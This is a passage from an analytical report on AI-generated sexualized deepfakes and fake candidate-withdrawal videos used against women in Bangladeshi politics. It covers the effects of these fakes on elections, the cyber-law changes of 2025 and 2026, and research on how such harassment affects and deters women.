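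The interim government that followed Hasina replaced the Cyber Security Act with the Cyber Security Ordinance, which English-language sources also call the Cyber Protection Ordinance. It took effect when it was published on 21 May 2025, according to Prothom Alo's *Govt issues gazette of Cyber Security Ordinance*. The ordinance made online abuse punishable and dropped nine sections of the old act, including those that criminalised criticism of the Liberation War, the national flag and Hasina's father, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, as The Daily Star's *Cybersecurity law* reported. The Daily Star's *Cyber security laws in Bangladesh* reports concern among lawyers and activists that successive governments had renamed the law without reforming it.

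The February 2026 election also had specific rules on AI. Abrar and Islam report that section 16(g) of the electoral code of conduct bans false, obscene, indecent or defamatory content, including AI-made content, that is meant to mislead voters or damage anyone's reputation. It applies regardless of gender and also protects people who are not candidates. It fits the clips of Farhana and Roy far better than any law in force in 2023 did.

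The ban's weakness is that it applies only to parties, candidates and people acting on a candidate's behalf. A page like Bangla News Point, with no known owner and no proven link to a party, would fall outside it unless somebody could show who it was working for. The Supreme Court lawyer Jyotirmoy Barua told Dismislab that the law was not clear enough and that the Election Commission should have required labels on AI content.

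Enforcement was slow to start. In mid-January 2026, less than four weeks before the vote, Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act* found no reported action against anyone. The government had set up a hotline and four email addresses for complaints and said it was processing the reports. The fakes then in circulation included AI-generated women in bikinis who promised to vote for an Islamist party. These fakes used the same stigma as the clip of Farhana, but to embarrass a party rather than a particular woman. Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* cites a Daily Star count of nearly 97 AI-generated items on Facebook before the election, many of them widely shared.

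### Farhana and the new cyber law

The parliament elected that month, in which the BNP had a majority, made the ordinance permanent law on 10 April 2026. DigiBanglaTech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened* (2026) reports that it passed by unanimous voice vote, on a day when members approved 20 bills converting the interim government's ordinances. On 30 June, parliament amended the law to deal with harmful and defamatory AI content. BSS's *Cyber Security Amendment Bill, 2026 passed in JS* (2026) reports that the information technology minister told members the change would make platforms, including Meta, remove disputed content within a set time. The telecommunications regulator and other approved agencies also gained powers to block content and request users' data.

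Farhana, one of the best-known victims of such videos, was by then an independent member. She joined another independent and five members of the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami in asking for further review and public consultation before the vote on the law, which its sponsors presented as a remedy for deepfakes. The House rejected the request. BSS does not give her reasons, and asking for consultation does not mean she opposed removing deepfakes.

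The government was soon preparing a further amendment. In September the home minister said it would protect women and young people from cyberbullying, according to The Bangladesh Today's *Cyber law to protect journalists, curb cyberbullying, restore decency online* (2026). Human rights groups saw the amendment as a return to the Digital Security Act. Four of them objected in a joint statement, Front Line Defenders' *Draft Cyber Protection (Amendment) Act 2026 poses serious risk*, to prison terms of up to ten years for spreading rumours and disinformation, and to vague terms such as "humiliation" and "bullying".

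Those terms could cover a rude joke about a minister as easily as a sexualized deepfake. In June the home minister had justified changing the law by citing attacks on the character of important political figures and their families, which suggests that politicians in power expected to benefit too. The proposal was still a draft in late November, when Amnesty International warned that it would give agencies arbitrary powers to remove or block content, as IANS's *Rights body raises alarm over potential misuse of Bangladesh's proposed cyber law* (2026) reported.

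## What harm did the videos do, and did the abuse continue?

The fake videos could not have made Farhana or Roy lose in January 2024, because the BNP boycotted the election and neither woman was on the ballot. It is more plausible that the videos hurt their reputations and discouraged other women from entering politics, but such harm is hard to measure. Farhana has said little about the fakes, Roy has made no known statement, and the studies of how such attacks affect Bangladeshi women are small. Sexualized fakes continued after Hasina's government fell in August 2024, although many of the best-known targets since then have come from the student movement and the party that grew out of it.

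### The fakes that could have changed a result

The deepfakes that could most directly have affected votes were the videos in which Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum appeared to withdraw, which were not sexual. BOOM (2024) dates the videos to the eve of the poll, while Raso, in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, dates the Nigar video to polling day. Either way, the candidates had only hours to respond.

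According to the caption on the fake video, Nigar was withdrawing out of respect for the prime minister's decision and asking people to vote for Shamim Haider Patwary of the Jatiya Party. Voters had some reason to believe this, because the Awami League had already withdrawn its candidate from the seat under a deal with the Jatiya Party. The forgers had animated a picture from Nigar's Facebook profile, and her lips did not match the words. Her two real pages, which had about 10,000 likes between them, carried posts telling followers that the announcement was false.

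Aman writes in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* that the Begum video used very similar language. Gaibandha Gazette and Bornil Bogura, the pages that spread the two videos, opened on the same day, which suggests that one group was behind both. The main rival in each seat belonged to the Jatiya Party, but that doesn't show that the party or its candidates ordered the videos. No one has shown comparable evidence of who was behind the fakes of Farhana and Roy.

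Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes, and BOOM says it may be impossible to work out how the video affected her total. It could have decided the seat by moving about 1,500 of her supporters to the winner, or by keeping nearly 3,000 at home. Either is possible, since the two seats had about 720,000 voters between them, but nobody has reported how many of her supporters saw the video. Nigar won, though her video may have reduced her margin. Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections, 10 tactics used more* says that it confused many voters, but the available evidence for this is a handful of approving comments under the post, such as "Good news".

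Some false withdrawal claims did not involve AI. Aman describes one posted from a fake Facebook account about a candidate in Naogaon and another in a doctored news graphic about a candidate in Chattogram. Begum also complained of a fake account in her name. The tactic returned in February 2026 in the Khagrachhari constituency, where Chakma (2026) found false withdrawal claims about two candidates, one in a fake news graphic and the other in an AI-generated video.

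### Did AI matter in the elections of 2023 and 2024?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on these elections, though not subtler ones. Their main reason is that votes are very hard to change by any method, because most voters already have party loyalties and social ties that outweigh new information. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in the United States that found campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom people chose in general elections.

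Simon and Altay also argue that there was little AI material to have an effect. Researchers in India found fewer than two dozen AI-generated items among 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. For Bangladesh, Simon and Altay cite Rahman and colleagues' finding that deepfakes made up 1.9 percent of debunked falsehoods. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* adds that AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but not to distribute, which is the harder part.

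This is a good argument against the claim that deepfakes decided the overall Bangladeshi election, which the boycott had largely settled in advance. It is weaker for the withdrawal videos. A voter who believes that a candidate has quit may stay at home or switch without changing any political opinion, so experiments on persuasion are a poor guide to these videos' effects. The share of deepfakes among fact-checks also does not measure how a single video affected a close race. Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic systems, and an election held without the main opposition and after thousands of arrests is at best a marginal example.

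The main reply to them is that votes are the wrong measure of harm for sexualized fakes, and they largely agree. They write that AI-generated fake nudes can humiliate and threaten women and may have "a chilling effect on their participation in politics", and they worry that alarm about election results draws attention away from this harassment.

They also say that the root problem is the people who misuse AI, since misogynists have always found ways to harm others. The Bangladesh case partly supports this, because mislabelled party photographs were used to make the same accusation as the bikini clip. But AI increases the quantity of abuse, because a person with a face-swapping app can make a new video of the same woman every day, as someone later did to the activist Farzana Sithi.

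### What happened to Farhana and Roy

Farhana's only known comment on the bikini video is her remark to the Associated Press that people trust whatever they see on Facebook. It does not describe how the video affected her. Without a statement from Roy, there is no basis for saying how the fake of her affected her life or career.

Farhana won the Brahmanbaria-2 constituency by 38,000 votes in the February 2026 election, so the fakes did not end her career. She stood as an independent because the BNP had refused her a nomination, and the party expelled her. In an interview with Global Voices after the vote, she attributed the refusal to money, flattery and male patronage, and her expulsion to her criticism of extortion by party members. She did not mention the fakes of 2023 and 2024, so there is no sign that they led the party to refuse her the nomination.

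The abuse continued during the campaign. According to Global Voices, political parties and unaffiliated users from across the spectrum attacked her online, including with AI-generated sexual content. The interviewer raised her frequent allegation that major parties had deployed armies of bots. Awami League supporters were the natural suspects in 2023, but by 2026 her opponents included her own former party. The article does not describe individual fakes or say who made them. It also says she endured worse harassment than any other woman candidate in this or past elections, but offers no comparison to support this.

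Farhana played down the effect on voters. She described "an enormous gulf" between Facebook bot accounts and the villages where she campaigned, and said working-class people there were too busy earning a living to care about social media. She thought the insults had made many ordinary people support her more firmly. Her winning margin is consistent with this account, although a candidate who has just won has a motive to believe it. Nobody has measured how many votes the abuse gained or lost her.

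Her success is also weak evidence about how other women would fare. She had worked in the constituency since 2017, was nationally famous and came from a political family, advantages few newcomers have. A woman who decided not to stand after seeing what happened to Farhana would not appear in any election result. Farhana called politics "exhaustingly difficult" for women, but also urged the next generation not to see themselves as permanent victims.

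### Did the attacks deter other women?

The best evidence on deterrence comes from *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (Sultana, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews of 30 to 45 minutes with 15 women aged 18 to 45, including students, professionals and homemakers. The women said people tend to blame the woman in a sexual deepfake even when they know it is fake. One participant said people would excuse a man in the same position because "he is just a boy".

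The study opens with a 23-year-old student in Rajshahi, whom the researchers call Riya. She was active in several student organisations until some of her peers circulated explicit images with her face added. She came under pressure to resign from all of them, and her mother told her to leave university. Riya did not go to the police because she doubted they could find the culprits and feared a complaint would attract press attention. Other participants expected the police to ask why they had put photographs online.

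Riya's case shows how a fake can push a woman out of public life even if nobody believes it. But the sample is small, all the women had some internet access, and the researchers relied on what participants told them. Most of the women were not politicians, and the researchers did not ask about Farhana or Roy.

For *Targeted for Speaking Out*, Shuchy and Uddin interviewed 25 women activists between May and August 2025 and analysed 100 posts from Facebook and Telegram. One woman's father forbade her to run in an election, and her mother cried over vulgar reels. Another turned off comments on her Facebook posts, and users attacked her for it. A third said that after someone faked an audio clip of her, every comment on her appearances referred to it. Deepfakes and doctored videos were rarer than other attacks, but the researchers judged them disproportionately damaging.

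Several participants said that a late fact-check rarely repaired a reputation, while a quick fact-check had allowed one woman to return to public debate. Quick debunking may therefore have limited the damage from the 2023 clips, even though the videos kept circulating. But this inference relies on the impressions of a few activists. Shuchy and Uddin chose women whom the attacks had affected, mostly in Dhaka and other large cities, so their findings cannot show how common such experiences are. Women who have already left activism are also harder to find and interview, so the study could understate how many gave up.

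For *She's That Type Anyway*, Shuchy and Uddin (2026) monitored public Facebook pages, profiles and groups from September 2024 to December 2025 and analysed 327 items aimed at politically visible women, including AI-generated images, edited photographs and comments. Users often admitted that an image looked fake but argued that the woman deserved it anyway. The researchers conclude that labelling an image as false does not undo its main harm, because the humiliation does not depend on anyone being deceived.

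Those comments are the closest thing to Bangladeshi evidence for Nighat Dad's similar view, but they do not show what viewers in general believe. People who comment on such posts are probably more hostile than those who scroll past, and the researchers kept only items that fitted their definition of moralized misogyny, abuse that punishes women for breaking moral rules. The researchers also noticed that users attacked men mostly over corruption, violence or incompetence, but did not compare the sexes systematically.

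Election figures also don't show whether abuse is keeping women from running. Women made up only about 4 percent of candidates in February 2026, and 30 of the 51 parties fielded none, according to the Lokmat Times. Abuse could explain this, or parties not selecting women, or both. Farhana favours the second explanation. She told Global Voices that only 3 percent of the BNP's nominees were women and that almost all of them had inherited a father's or husband's seat.

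### New targets after Hasina's fall

The protests that brought down Hasina made a new group of women famous, and many soon became targets. Activate Rights, a Bangladeshi non-profit, reviewed 64 fact-checks of online abuse against women published between August 2024 and September 2025. According to Prothom Alo's *Online violence against women increases with their presence in political space*, its researchers identified 17 women who had faced persistent attacks. Three were leaders of the National Citizen Party (NCP), which student leaders founded after the uprising, and only one was from the BNP. Four were targeted because of a male relative, including the daughter of an official in the interim government's press office.

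Farhana also remained a target, though the style of the fakes changed. Dhaka Stream reports that BanglaFact's list includes three items about her from after the uprising. Two were false wedding stories, one of which used ordinary footage of a prayer ceremony and so was a cheapfake. The third was a fake television news graphic about a supposed scandal with an actor.

The fakes of Farzana Sithi, a student activist and model, look more like the earlier dance videos of Farhana. In *Bangladeshi Activist Targeted with Deepfake Videos, Violating Meta's Policies*, Tabasum found 133 deepfakes of Sithi on one Facebook profile that used her name. The profile's owner posted them between 13 December 2024 and 17 March 2025, an average of more than one a day. Tabasum traced two of them to videos of Indian content creators, with Sithi's face swapped in for theirs. The five most popular deepfakes had over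 4.1 million views in total.

The owner repeatedly asked viewers for Stars, worth one US cent each, but a commercial motive did little to lessen the harm to Sithi. Many commenters believed the dances were hers, and some wrote that she should be raped. She told Tabasum that strangers questioned her and her family about the videos whenever they went out. She had reported the profile to Facebook several times, and IT specialists had offered to get the material removed for $100 to $150, which she could not afford. Hers is the clearest first-hand account of how face-swapped videos affected a Bangladeshi woman in public life, and it is far more detailed than anything Farhana or Roy has said.

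The attacks on Tasnim Jara, a doctor with a popular YouTube health channel, were more varied. The Business Standard's *Dismislab debunks sexualised posts, drug ads targeted at Tasnim Jara* reports that they grew sharply after she joined the NCP in February 2025. Dismislab found 62 defamatory Facebook posts about her between March and August that year. Together with fake advertisements that used her image, they drew nearly 7.4 million views. Some of the posts were deepfakes, including images of her in swimsuits and a video in which sexual dialogue replaced her pregnancy advice, but 23 used genuine photographs with sexual captions.

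The Business Standard calls this a coordinated campaign and says that more than 130 administrators ran the 62 pages involved. That number shows how widely the material spread but is weak evidence of coordination, because one page can have several administrators and unconnected pages often copy popular posts. At least 17 pages used Jara's name or image to sell products such as sexual health drugs and weight-loss pills. Jara said she had reported many of the fakes but received little or no help from the platforms.

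### The February 2026 election

By the 2026 election, AI fakes targeted all sides. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) describes deepfakes of the exiled Hasina making statements she never made, and AI content raising questions about Khaleda Zia's political ability. Although both targets were women, these fakes were about power and legitimacy.

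Less prominent women faced sexual material, despite election rules that banned obscene AI content. Activate Rights studied the campaign from 11 December 2025 to 16 February 2026 and found that people had used generative AI to make explicit images of women candidates, and that women received a disproportionate share of online abuse given how few of them stood. IANS's *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* (2026) repeats these findings from The Daily Star but omits how many images there were, whom they showed and how widely they spread. The day before the vote, the United Nations (2026) noted concerns from women's groups about harassment of candidates and voters, including digital violence.

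These images were more extreme than the clips of Farhana and Roy as reporters describe them. The women they targeted were candidates, so the images could have lost them votes as well as humiliated them. No study has measured whether they did. One of these candidates, Taslima Akhter, who stood in Dhaka-12, said online harassment would not stop her from campaigning, according to the Lokmat Times.

The abuse continued after the election. On 26 November 2026 the newspaper Manab Zamin reported that many women were censoring themselves online to avoid organised attacks. Sakia Haque, who co-founded a women's travel group, told the paper that people had welcomed her when she toured all 64 districts by motorcycle, but that she received obscene comments and rape threats on social media.
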